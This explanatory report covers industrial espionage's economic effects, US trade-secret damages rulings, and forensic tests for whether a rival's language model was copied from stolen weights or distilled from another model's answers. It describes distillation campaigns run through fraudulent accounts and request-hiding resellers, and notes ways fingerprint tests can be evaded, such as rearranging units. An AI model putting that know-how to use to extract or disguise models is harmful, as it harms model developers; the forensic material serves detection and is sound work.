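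East German electronics, like Soviet computing, fell further behind even though it received far more stolen information than any other industry. In 1989 West German productivity in electronics was 416 per cent higher than East Germany's, and the 2017 version estimates that the gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. Stasi evaluators rated under 3 per cent of the items they assessed "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. The study detected no effect from items rated "average" or "valuable". A count of stolen documents is therefore a poor measure of damage. The ratings were also an imperfect guide, since items rated low seemed to help too. Espionage helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand and apply what they received.

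Industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents later, which suggests that copying displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had concluded from Stasi files that the espionage programme ultimately failed, partly for this reason. Glitz and Meyersson accept that espionage crowded out research but find that the gains were larger.

The study has limits that matter for damage assessments. A keyword shows what an item was about, but not whether a factory used it. The productivity figures were reconstructed later from the records of a planned economy. Military and aerospace items fell outside the 16 industries, so the results provide little evidence about weapons. The study measures the thief's gain, which can differ greatly from the owner's loss. It found almost no effect on West German productivity, probably because firms in the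 two countries rarely competed for the same customers.

### Limits of the archives

Governments choose which records to release, and an intelligence service that wants heroes will choose records of its successes. The Soviet Union denied for decades that it spied at all. CIA's *New Light on Old Spies* describes how it then began to publicise its agents. After 1991, veterans of Soviet intelligence claimed much of the credit for the Soviet atomic bomb, and physicists who had worked on it objected. Both groups had reputations to protect, as did the Chinese weapons scientists whose memoirs stress self-reliance.

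The Stasi's figures show that spies can't be assumed to exaggerate the value of their work. Its technology chief put the annual benefit of stolen technology at more than 1.5 billion East German marks by the end of the 1980s. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the benefit for 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks, several times as much. The Stasi may have counted only the savings that factories reported, and factory managers had little reason to tell superiors how much of a new product was stolen.

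Archives cannot record what would have happened without the theft. The East German study comes closest to showing this because it compares 16 industries that received different amounts of information over two decades. The Soviet Union had only one atomic bomb project, so Holloway's estimate of one to two years remains a historian's judgement, although he had far better evidence than the congressional staff had in 1951.

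### The pattern of errors

| Case | Estimate at the time | Later evidence | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and other atomic spies | At least 18 months saved | One to two years saved; Hall had also spied | Missed a spy; value about right |
| Cambridge spies | Moscow had whatever Burgess and Maclean had seen | Three more spies; Moscow distrusted all five in 1943–44 | Loss too low; Soviet trust too high for a time |
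| Pollard | Exceptional harm; some later blamed him for agents' deaths | Ames and Hanssen had betrayed the agents | Blamed one spy for others' damage |
| Farewell | No evidence of an organised campaign | More than 3,500 requests met in five years | Loss far too low; value still disputed |

In three of the four cases, officials at first underestimated how much information spies had taken or how many spies were involved. The clear overestimates were of the effects, such as Laurence's estimate of ten years and the deaths attributed to Pollard. An upper bound based on the access of known spies can therefore be too low even when an estimate of what the adversary gained from them is too high. Assessors should keep the two estimates separate, because an error in one does not cancel an error in the other.

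Four cases cannot show how often either mistake occurs, particularly when they are famous for dramatic discoveries. An agency learns of an undercount when someone catches another spy or a defector brings out a list. If it spends millions responding to a theft that never happened, it may never discover the mistake, because the adversary has no file on such a theft. False alarms are therefore probably more common than these cases suggest. The cases also leave out thefts that nobody ever detected, which would add to the undercounts.

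## Valuing a stolen trade secret when its use is unproven

In the East German study, stolen secrets helped the thief's industries and did almost no measurable harm to the owner's. American courts face the same gap between the taker's gain and the owner's loss when they set damages for a stolen trade secret. The award can vary by hundreds of millions of dollars depending on which of the two the court counts.

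### What the owner must prove

Trade secret owners can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set out what they must prove. The owner must have a valid trade secret, which means information that it took reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and the defendant must have misappropriated it.

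Disclosing or using a trade secret without consent is misappropriation. Merely acquiring it is also misappropriation if the person knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent development. The turbine maker would therefore have no claim against a competitor that had bought a blade and measured it.

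An owner can win a case by proving acquisition alone, but winning damages is harder. Under the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a court can award damages for the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the taker that the award for loss does not already cover. It can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly what the taker would have paid for a licence. The royalty is for "unauthorized disclosure or use", so an owner who can prove only that a rival holds a copy may not qualify for one. If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award a further sum of up to twice the damages as punishment.

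### Three figures for the same theft

Suppose a company spent $200 million developing a manufacturing process. An engineer left for a rival and took the complete instructions, which have sat unused on the rival's servers ever since. The company has lost no customers and cut no prices, so its lost profit is zero.

The company's lawyers could argue instead that the files give the rival a head start. If the rival would have needed eight months to work out the process by itself, and each month of earlier sales is worth $5 million, the head start is worth $40 million. Or they could argue that the rival has saved up to $200 million in research costs.

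The rival can challenge both of the larger figures. The $40 million is only a forecast, because a head start earns the rival nothing until it begins to use the secret. The length of the head start also depends on how soon the rival could have learned the secret lawfully. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes ams-OSRAM v. Renesas, in which the court measured the head start from when someone could have reverse-engineered the information, even if the defendant did so later. Easy reverse engineering would also undermine the $200 million, since the rival would never have needed to repeat the whole research programme.

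### Epic v. Tata

Epic Systems sells medical records software. Tata Consultancy Services, which had a competing product called Med Mantra, was working for Kaiser Permanente, one of Epic's largest customers. A Tata employee improperly obtained a login to Epic's customer website and shared it, and Tata's staff downloaded at least 1,600 files in two years. Someone at Tata then used some of the information in a spreadsheet comparing Med Mantra with Epic's software.

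The jury awarded $140 million for Tata's use of the spreadsheet, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the award in 2020. In its opinion, which Epic Systems (2021) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court, the appeals court explained how the jury could have reached that figure. Epic had spent $306 million developing the information in the spreadsheet. Its expert subtracted the cost of computer code that Tata had not received, adjusted for the technology's age, and arrived at about $200 million. Tata's expert replied that engineers in India cost 30 to 40 per cent less, and taking 30 per cent off $200 million gives $140 million.

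The same deductions would reduce the $200 million in the example. If the rival took three quarters of the research, a fifth of that was out of date, and the rival's engineers cost 30 per cent less, the avoided cost would be $84 million.

Tata argued that the spreadsheet was a "stale marketing document" and could not have been worth $140 million. The court held that a jury could reasonably find otherwise, because Tata had used the spreadsheet to judge what it would take to compete in the American market. This is a generous view of the benefit, since Tata failed to win Kaiser's business, but a company does gain something by learning at someone else's expense whether a market is worth entering.

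The jury also awarded $100 million for Tata's use of Epic's other files. The trial judge struck out this award, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. Epic had proved that Tata downloaded information about its laboratory software and later built a laboratory product for another client, but it had no evidence connecting the two. A Tata manager testified that he knew Epic's information had improved Med Mantra. When lawyers pressed him on how he knew, he could not remember, and what he did know came from the spreadsheet.

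Tata had also failed to preserve logs that would have shown who visited Epic's website and when. The trial judge told the jurors that if Tata had destroyed evidence in bad faith, they could assume the evidence would have helped Epic. The Seventh Circuit held that this assumption could support other evidence of use but could not replace it, because otherwise a jury could award any amount on any theory. So even when the defendant is to blame for the missing records, a court will not assume the worst case. The Seventh Circuit also limited Epic's punitive damages to $140 million, equal to its compensatory damages.

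### The split over avoided costs

TriZetto sells Facets, a program that health insurers use to run their business. Syntel had serviced Facets as a contractor for TriZetto, then began to compete with TriZetto for that work. A jury found that Syntel had misappropriated TriZetto's trade secrets and awarded $285 million for the research costs Syntel had avoided.

The Second Circuit (2023), which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the award. Syntel had used the secrets in one upgrade for one insurer and made a profit of about $824,000. TriZetto's expert estimated its lost profits on that job at $8.5 million. The court reasoned that paying TriZetto for its research as well would have been a windfall, because TriZetto still had the secrets, Facets had become more valuable since the theft, and an injunction prevented Syntel from using the secrets again.

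The court did not rule out such awards in other cases. It said much might depend on how far the taker had used a secret to develop a competing product, how far it had destroyed the secret's value, and whether a court could stop the taker from profiting in future. But it declined to follow Epic or the Third Circuit's 2022 decision, which upheld $8.8 million in avoided costs for PPG Industries even though PPG had not shown a loss and already had an injunction.

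The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in another case involving Tata. Computer Sciences licensed software to Transamerica, an insurer, and Tata maintained it. Tata used the source code and manuals to develop its own platform, BaNCS. Computer Sciences found out in March 2019, when Tata's staff accidentally copied one of its employees on emails containing excerpts of the code.

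The Fifth Circuit upheld $56 million in avoided costs without requiring Computer Sciences to show any separate harm. The judges reasoned that if a company saves $1 million by stealing secrets that it continues to exploit, making it pay $1 million only puts it where it would have been if it had acted lawfully. This approach is closer to the wording of the DTSA, which allows damages for "any unjust enrichment" and does not mention a further injury.

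The Fifth Circuit did find that Tata was partly paying twice, because the trial judge had ordered it to pay for developing BaNCS and had also barred it from using the version it had developed. The court reasoned that a company that pays the full cost of developing software should be able to use the result, and it had the trial judge lift that ban. Tata still could not keep or use the secrets.

On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026), so the outcome still depends partly on where the owner sues. Lawyers disagree about the Seventh Circuit's position. Faegre Drinker groups it with the Second Circuit, while Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)* groups it with the Fifth. Farella's reading fits Epic better, because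 the Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million for a company that had suffered no economic loss, though under Wisconsin law rather than the DTSA.

The split matters less when a secret has never been used. Epic, TriZetto and Computer Sciences could all prove at least one use. The Fifth Circuit was considering secrets that the taker continues to exploit, and Epic lost its $100 million because it could prove only downloads. The company in the example would probably struggle to win $200 million in any of these courts. Its best argument would be that a defendant owes at least the value of whatever it wrongfully took, even if the taking caused no measurable harm, a rule from a treatise that the Fifth Circuit quoted.

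### How TriZetto's lost profits grew

After losing the $285 million, TriZetto could still seek the $142 million royalty its expert had also proposed, which was half of the research costs Syntel had supposedly avoided. A trial judge rejected that too, because New York law measures damages by the owner's loss, as Faegre Drinker's *Under New York Law, Trade Secret Damages Must Reflect Plaintiff’s Actual Loss* (2024) explains.

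TriZetto then won nearly $70 million in lost profits at a retrial. According to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026), TriZetto argued that Syntel's cheaper service had forced it to cut prices for six clients, and that those cuts had lowered prices for other clients. TriZetto normally tied its prices to inflation, so its experts could estimate what it would have charged without the cuts. TriZetto's earlier figure of $8.5 million had covered only the one upgrade. An owner's "actual loss" can therefore be as open to argument as the taker's savings.

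Punitive damages, legal fees and interest raised the total to $297.9 million in April 2026. Syntel's parent company, Atos (2026), announced in May that it had appealed.

The rulings suggest how particular facts would affect the award in the example.

| Fact | Likely effect on the award | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can prove copying but not use | Keeps it near zero | Epic's claim for other files |
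| The rival used the secret to build its own product | Moves it towards $200 million, less deductions | Computer Sciences v. Tata |
| The rival published the secret or destroyed its value | Moves it towards $200 million | Suggested in Syntel v. TriZetto |
| An injunction prevents any further use | Moves it away from $200 million | Syntel v. TriZetto |
| Reverse engineering would have taken two months | Cuts the head start to $10 million | ams-OSRAM v. Renesas |
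| The owner cut prices to keep its customers | Raises lost profit above zero | TriZetto's retrial |

### Intended loss in criminal sentencing

Prosecutors can convict someone of stealing a trade secret without proving that anyone used it, but the secret's value affects the sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the defendant intended. Under the table in force in 2022, a loss of $200 million added 26 levels to the score that guides the sentence, $40 million added 22, and zero added none.

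United States v. You shows how hard it is to estimate the loss a thief intended to cause. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical, took files on coatings for the inside of drink cans, which she planned to use in a business in China. The coatings had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop. A jury convicted her in 2021, and the judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had made mistakes in calculating the intended loss.

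The guidelines defined intended loss as financial harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict". They let judges consider a secret's development cost when estimating a loss, but that cost is weak evidence of what a thief meant to do. Someone who copies a $120 million formula leaves the owners with the original, and might hope to take $10 million in sales from them or plan to sell only to customers they would never have reached.

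### Cases over AI secrets

Waymo v. Uber ended before a jury could value the allegedly stolen trade secrets. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to start a company, which Uber then bought. Waymo had good evidence of the downloads but less that the files had influenced Uber's designs. In February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, Uber settled by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promising not to use Waymo's confidential information. That figure reflects what both companies feared from a verdict, so it's a poor guide to the value of the files. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

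xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not get as far as a trial. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The judge did not let it try again.

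The dismissal left open xAI's separate case against Li and whether any of xAI's information had reached OpenAI. It shows how hard it can be to get a case started, because an owner needs specific facts about use before a court will let it search a rival's records, and most of those facts are in the records. Computer Sciences avoided this problem because of a misdirected email. An AI company might sometimes get evidence without those records by testing the rival's model for signs of copying.

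The government had more evidence in its case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to a personal account. He founded an AI company in China while still working for Google, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. This is strong evidence that he took the files and planned to use them, but it doesn't prove that he built anything with them.

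A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August a judge overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

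Ding is appealing the rest of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on a Beijing investment firm and on three entities connected with that firm. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions did not require a court to value Google's files.

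### Orders that do not require a valuation

When an owner cannot prove use, a court order may help more than damages. The DTSA lets courts forbid threatened as well as actual misappropriation, so the owner can ask for an injunction before the rival has used anything. Courts can also require steps to protect the secret and, in extraordinary circumstances, have officials seize property without warning the other side.

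The trial judge in TriZetto's case ordered Syntel to remove 104 secrets from its possession and quarantine them. The trial judge in the Computer Sciences case put Tata under a monitor for ten years and barred, for 18 months, Tata employees who had seen the secrets from working on its software for the American market. In 2017 the judge in Waymo's case ordered Uber to return the downloaded files, keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors, and account for everyone who had seen the material.

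Inspecting the rival's computers can also help settle the valuation. If a forensic expert finds that nobody has opened the files since they arrived, an award near zero looks right. If the expert finds parts of them in an engineer's project folder, it becomes much easier to argue that the rival gained a head start and avoided costs. The expert should save a copy of the evidence before anyone deletes the files, as after an intrusion.

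Owners sometimes give up damages in exchange for an injunction. IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) mentions a medical device company whose $452 million award was reduced to $59.4 million in exchange for a permanent injunction. The company might have lost some of the larger sum on appeal, but it evidently placed a high value on keeping a competitor from using its secrets.

A deletion order can't erase what engineers remember, and the rival may have copies that inspectors never find. Orders are also useless against an unidentified intruder or a foreign intelligence service that ignores them. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, a large award for avoided costs is easiest to justify when an injunction can't stop the taker, but those are often the cases where the owner is least likely to collect any money.

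### Using a court's figure in a damage assessment

Court records can be useful for assessing the harm to a country or to the public because they contain sworn evidence about who had the files and what they did with them, and because the parties' experts have challenged each other's estimates. To estimate what a foreign competitor saved, an assessor could apply the deductions from Epic, allowing for what the competitor actually received, how old the information was, and what its own engineers would have cost.

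The awards themselves should be used more cautiously as estimates of a secret's value. Less than a quarter of TriZetto's $297.9 million is compensation for lost profits, and two thirds of the $168 million that Tata owes Computer Sciences is punishment. Civil courts also treat a fact as established once it is more likely than not. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival in the example used the secret and gained a $40 million head start, the court can award the full $40 million, although the probability-weighted estimate is $24 million. If the chance is 40 per cent, the court should award nothing, although the weighted estimate is $16 million.

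Both parties' profits may have little to do with the harm to everyone else. Suppose a security company spends $2 million finding a flaw in the software that controls water-treatment plants, and a thief copies the research. The avoided cost is at most $2 million, even if someone could use the flaw to poison a city's water. The can coatings in the You case cost about sixty times as much to develop, but their theft endangered nobody.

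Government statements about national harm are often too broad to help value a particular theft. When the State Department announced the sanctions on Ding's company, its spokesman said that trade secret theft costs American industries billions of dollars a year. That figure covers all such thefts, so an assessor can't use it to estimate the harm from Ding's 2,000 pages.

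## Testing whether a rival's AI model came from stolen weights

Stolen weights are much easier to value after investigators show that a rival has used them. If the rival releases a model, investigators can test it as often as they like, whereas the Americans who suspected China of copying a warhead never had a Chinese warhead to examine. What investigators can prove from these tests depends mainly on whether they can get the model's weights or only its answers.

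### Four explanations for a similar model

Suppose a company finds signs of an intruder near its weights, and six months later a competitor releases a model with the same skills and turns of phrase. The competitor may have copied the weights and trained them a little further. It may have trained its own model on the answers of the company's model, which is called distillation. The two companies may have used the same public data and published methods. Or the competitor may have worked independently, and the models may be alike only because good models answer many questions in the same way.

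| Explanation | Rival's weights | Rival's answers | Owner's account logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Match far more closely than chance allows, unless someone has disguised them | Similar at first, including odd mistakes; further training can hide this | Nothing unusual |
| Distillation | No match | Similar, mainly in the skills the rival asked about | Very large numbers of questions, perhaps spread over many accounts |
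| Shared data or methods | No match | Similar, including mistakes found in the shared data | Nothing unusual |
| Independent work | No match | Similar where most good models agree | Nothing unusual |

Comparing weights can distinguish copying from the other explanations because training starts from random numbers. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use identical data. A distilled model also starts from its own random numbers, and it learns only from the other model's text. A close match between two sets of weights is therefore very hard to explain unless one came from the other or both came from a common ancestor. Many developers build on models that anyone can download, so an owner should rule out a common ancestor before accusing anyone.

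Similar answers are much weaker evidence of copied weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared various models' predictions with those of Llama 2, a model published by Meta. Predictions from CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than predictions from two independently trained models did. *DistDNA* (2026), which proposes a way to identify models from their answers, warns that a claim of copied weights needs evidence beyond similar responses.

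### Comparing two sets of weights

In the main test that Zhu and colleagues propose, the null hypothesis (the assumption the test is meant to disprove) is that the two models started from independent random numbers.

It relies on a quirk of how these models are built. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that run side by side, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, would not change a single answer. But ordinary training never swaps them, so a copied model keeps the order it inherited. The test has five steps:

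1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights of every unit.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Compare the order. In a copied model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models the pairs should look like a shuffled pack of cards.
4. Calculate how closely the two orders agree, and convert the result to a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this closely.
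5. Repeat this for the other layers and combine the p-values.

If a layer had only ten units, the units of two unrelated models would all pair in the right order by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. With thousands of units, the p-values for related models become far smaller.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's smaller Llama models, which gave 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to store as an ordinary number. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

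Whoever runs the test chooses its false-alarm rate. If they accuse only when the p-value is below one in a million, they will wrongly accuse the maker of an unrelated model about once in a million tests, provided that the model's training met the test's assumptions. To check whether shared training data would cause a false match, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, about what chance would produce.

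This version of the test fails if someone rearranges the units after copying them. A second version handles this by comparing two parts of each layer whose units must stay in matching order. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as p-values for unrelated models should be. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers had retrained part of a layer from scratch.

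Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start instead with the table of numbers that a model uses to represent words, and try to rotate or reorder one model's table to match the other's. Their method classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a public set of test cases, and any p-value cut-off from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10^125,105 gave the same results. They also found that adding enough random noise to ruin a model did not hide its origin.

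*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, though a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 per cent could also produce no errors in 107 tries. SOLAR's makers built it by stacking layers from a Mistral model, but the tool found no match because the two models have different numbers of layers. Zhang and Goldstein's method worked out which layers had gone where. A failure to find a match may therefore reflect the limits of the test.

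Most of these results come from published models whose makers, unlike a thief, had no reason to hide the models' origins. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints that others had thought robust. Nobody knows how often the tests would catch a thief who tried hard to evade them.

A neutral examiner could compare the two sets of weights in private, so the owner does not have to publish its own to use these tests. But unless the rival has published its weights, the owner needs the rival's cooperation or a court order to get them. A court order can be hard to get, as xAI found in its case against OpenAI.

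### When only the answers are available

An owner can plant a fingerprint in a model before release by training it to complete a meaningless phrase with, say, a random ten-digit number. An unrelated model would produce that number about once in ten billion tries. A distilled model would also be unlikely to produce it, since the rival would have had to send that phrase to the owner's model. But the owner has to plant the number before the theft, and further training may erase it.

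Some models have natural fingerprints. In 2024 people showed that Llama3-V was substantially a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein describe one of the clues, Llama3-V's ability to read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. This resembles the mapmaker's invented street, because a rival was unlikely to have acquired such an odd skill by accident. Natural fingerprints take little effort to use, but the owner can't calculate how often an unrelated model would share one.

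Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a fingerprint that the developer doesn't have to plant and that still allows an exact calculation. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the order is random, and a company that keeps its records knows what the order was. It can take a large sample of its training passages, measure how well the rival's model predicts each one, and check whether it predicts the later passages better. If the rival's model has no connection with the company's training run, which is the null hypothesis, the order should make no difference.

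Correlations were typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Chance often produces a correlation as large as 0.01 among 10,000 passages, but among a million passages, 0.01 is ten times the usual chance variation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned (trained further for particular uses) from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was no higher than about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. In a separate check, the order in which an OLMo model first saw its training data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, with a p-value below one in 10,000. This check required 256 million tokens of queries, which a suspicious rival might notice and block.

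A positive result would rule out shared data and independent work, because neither would leave traces of the secret random training order in the rival's model. It might not rule out distillation. In other experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the training order from samples of a model's text alone, so if a rival trained its model on enough of that text, its model might pick up the same traces. The company would know that the rival's model depended on its own, but might not know whether anyone had taken the weights.

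Simpler methods make more mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to recognise a model from the range of one-word replies it gives to a prompt. When set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the method wrongly matched 7.3 per cent of different models and missed 7.3 per cent of genuine matches. It also placed an Nvidia model that was openly based on Llama closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to Llama, apparently because heavy further training had changed its original response patterns. A test like this is useful for choosing which models to investigate, but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

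| Test | What it needs | Tried on | False alarms | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, main version | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs of models | Rate set by the user | Worked after 750 billion tokens |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both sets of weights | LeaFBench and 25 other models | None on LeaFBench | Worked after trillions of tokens |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 13 related models | None in 107 comparisons | Worked on models with long further training |
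| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The owner's training order and the rival's answers | 41 fine-tuned models | Rate set by the user | Worked after 2.3 trillion tokens, with many queries |
| *One Token Is Enough* | The rival's answers | 165 genuine and 27,060 false matches | 7.3 per cent | Sometimes failed |

A p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would match at least this closely, not the probability that the rival is innocent. Someone who checks 1,000 unrelated models with a cut-off of one in a thousand should expect about one false match. A wide search therefore needs a stricter cut-off than a test of a company already suspected for other reasons.

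### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known public dispute over such evidence began on 4 July 2025, when a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper online about Pangu Pro MoE, a model that the Chinese technology company Huawei had published a few days earlier. The paper argued that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had trained Pangu from scratch, as it said, rather than about theft.

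*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple test. For each layer, it measures how widely the weights in the attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another) are spread around their average. Plotting that spread from the first layer to the last gives a curve. The test then measures how closely two models' curves correlate. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the paper's twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba openly enlarged one of its own models in the way Huawei allegedly enlarged Qwen.

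Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes it as saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed the model independently on Huawei's Ascend chips.

HonestAGI had also pointed to notices in Huawei's code that assigned copyright to Alibaba's Qwen team. According to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025), Huawei answered that it had followed open-source licences and marked the borrowed code as they required. This answer reasonably explains the notices. They show that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's software, which is separate from the weights, and a company trying to hide its source would probably have deleted them.

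Other commentators objected that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to prove copying. The paper's own results partly supported this objection. Correlations among Alibaba's own models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, with the highest not far below the figure for Pangu, and twelve models are too few to estimate how often unrelated pairs would exceed 0.9. The paper also claimed that Pangu's main developers were probably aware of misconduct, which correlations between weights cannot show.

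Later evidence is more favourable to the method. On LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein found that it recognised 99.2 per cent of related models and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. If Pangu's result would pass the same cut-off, the likelihood ratio would be about 99, which would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent to about 92 per cent. This assumes that the benchmark's error rates hold for a model as unusual as Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

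HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. An anonymous person who claimed to work for Huawei then alleged that the company had used other companies' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. Nobody confirmed the person's identity, so the allegation adds little evidence. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

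Huawei could have provided early copies of Pangu, which would be much better evidence than a denial because they would show whether the model resembled Qwen from the start of training. Developers normally save copies as a model trains, and an honest developer that expects such an accusation has good reason to keep them.

Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party reran the analysis at the time, and that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the figures for unrelated models. Both companies had published their weights, so this case was unusually easy to investigate. A company that suspects that its secret model was stolen can seldom download the suspect's weights.

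### The distillation allegations of 2026

In 2026, American companies made a different accusation, that Chinese developers had trained models on the American models' answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it said the accounts broke its terms of service.

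VentureBeat reported that Anthropic linked accounts to Moonshot partly because information attached to some requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic said it had spotted this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

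OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The White House took up the issue on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed the campaigns on foreign entities "principally based in China". He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

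In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a more specific charge against Moonshot in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory on distillation. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The advisory also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. It said the six had together extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from.

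The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it sought, so outsiders can check some of the claims. Some of the dates are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek first released both models by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until that August and September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later, but the period they gave would still be wrong. The mistake doesn't undermine the general finding, which matches what the American developers had reported separately, but it is a reason not to rely on the details without seeing the underlying records.

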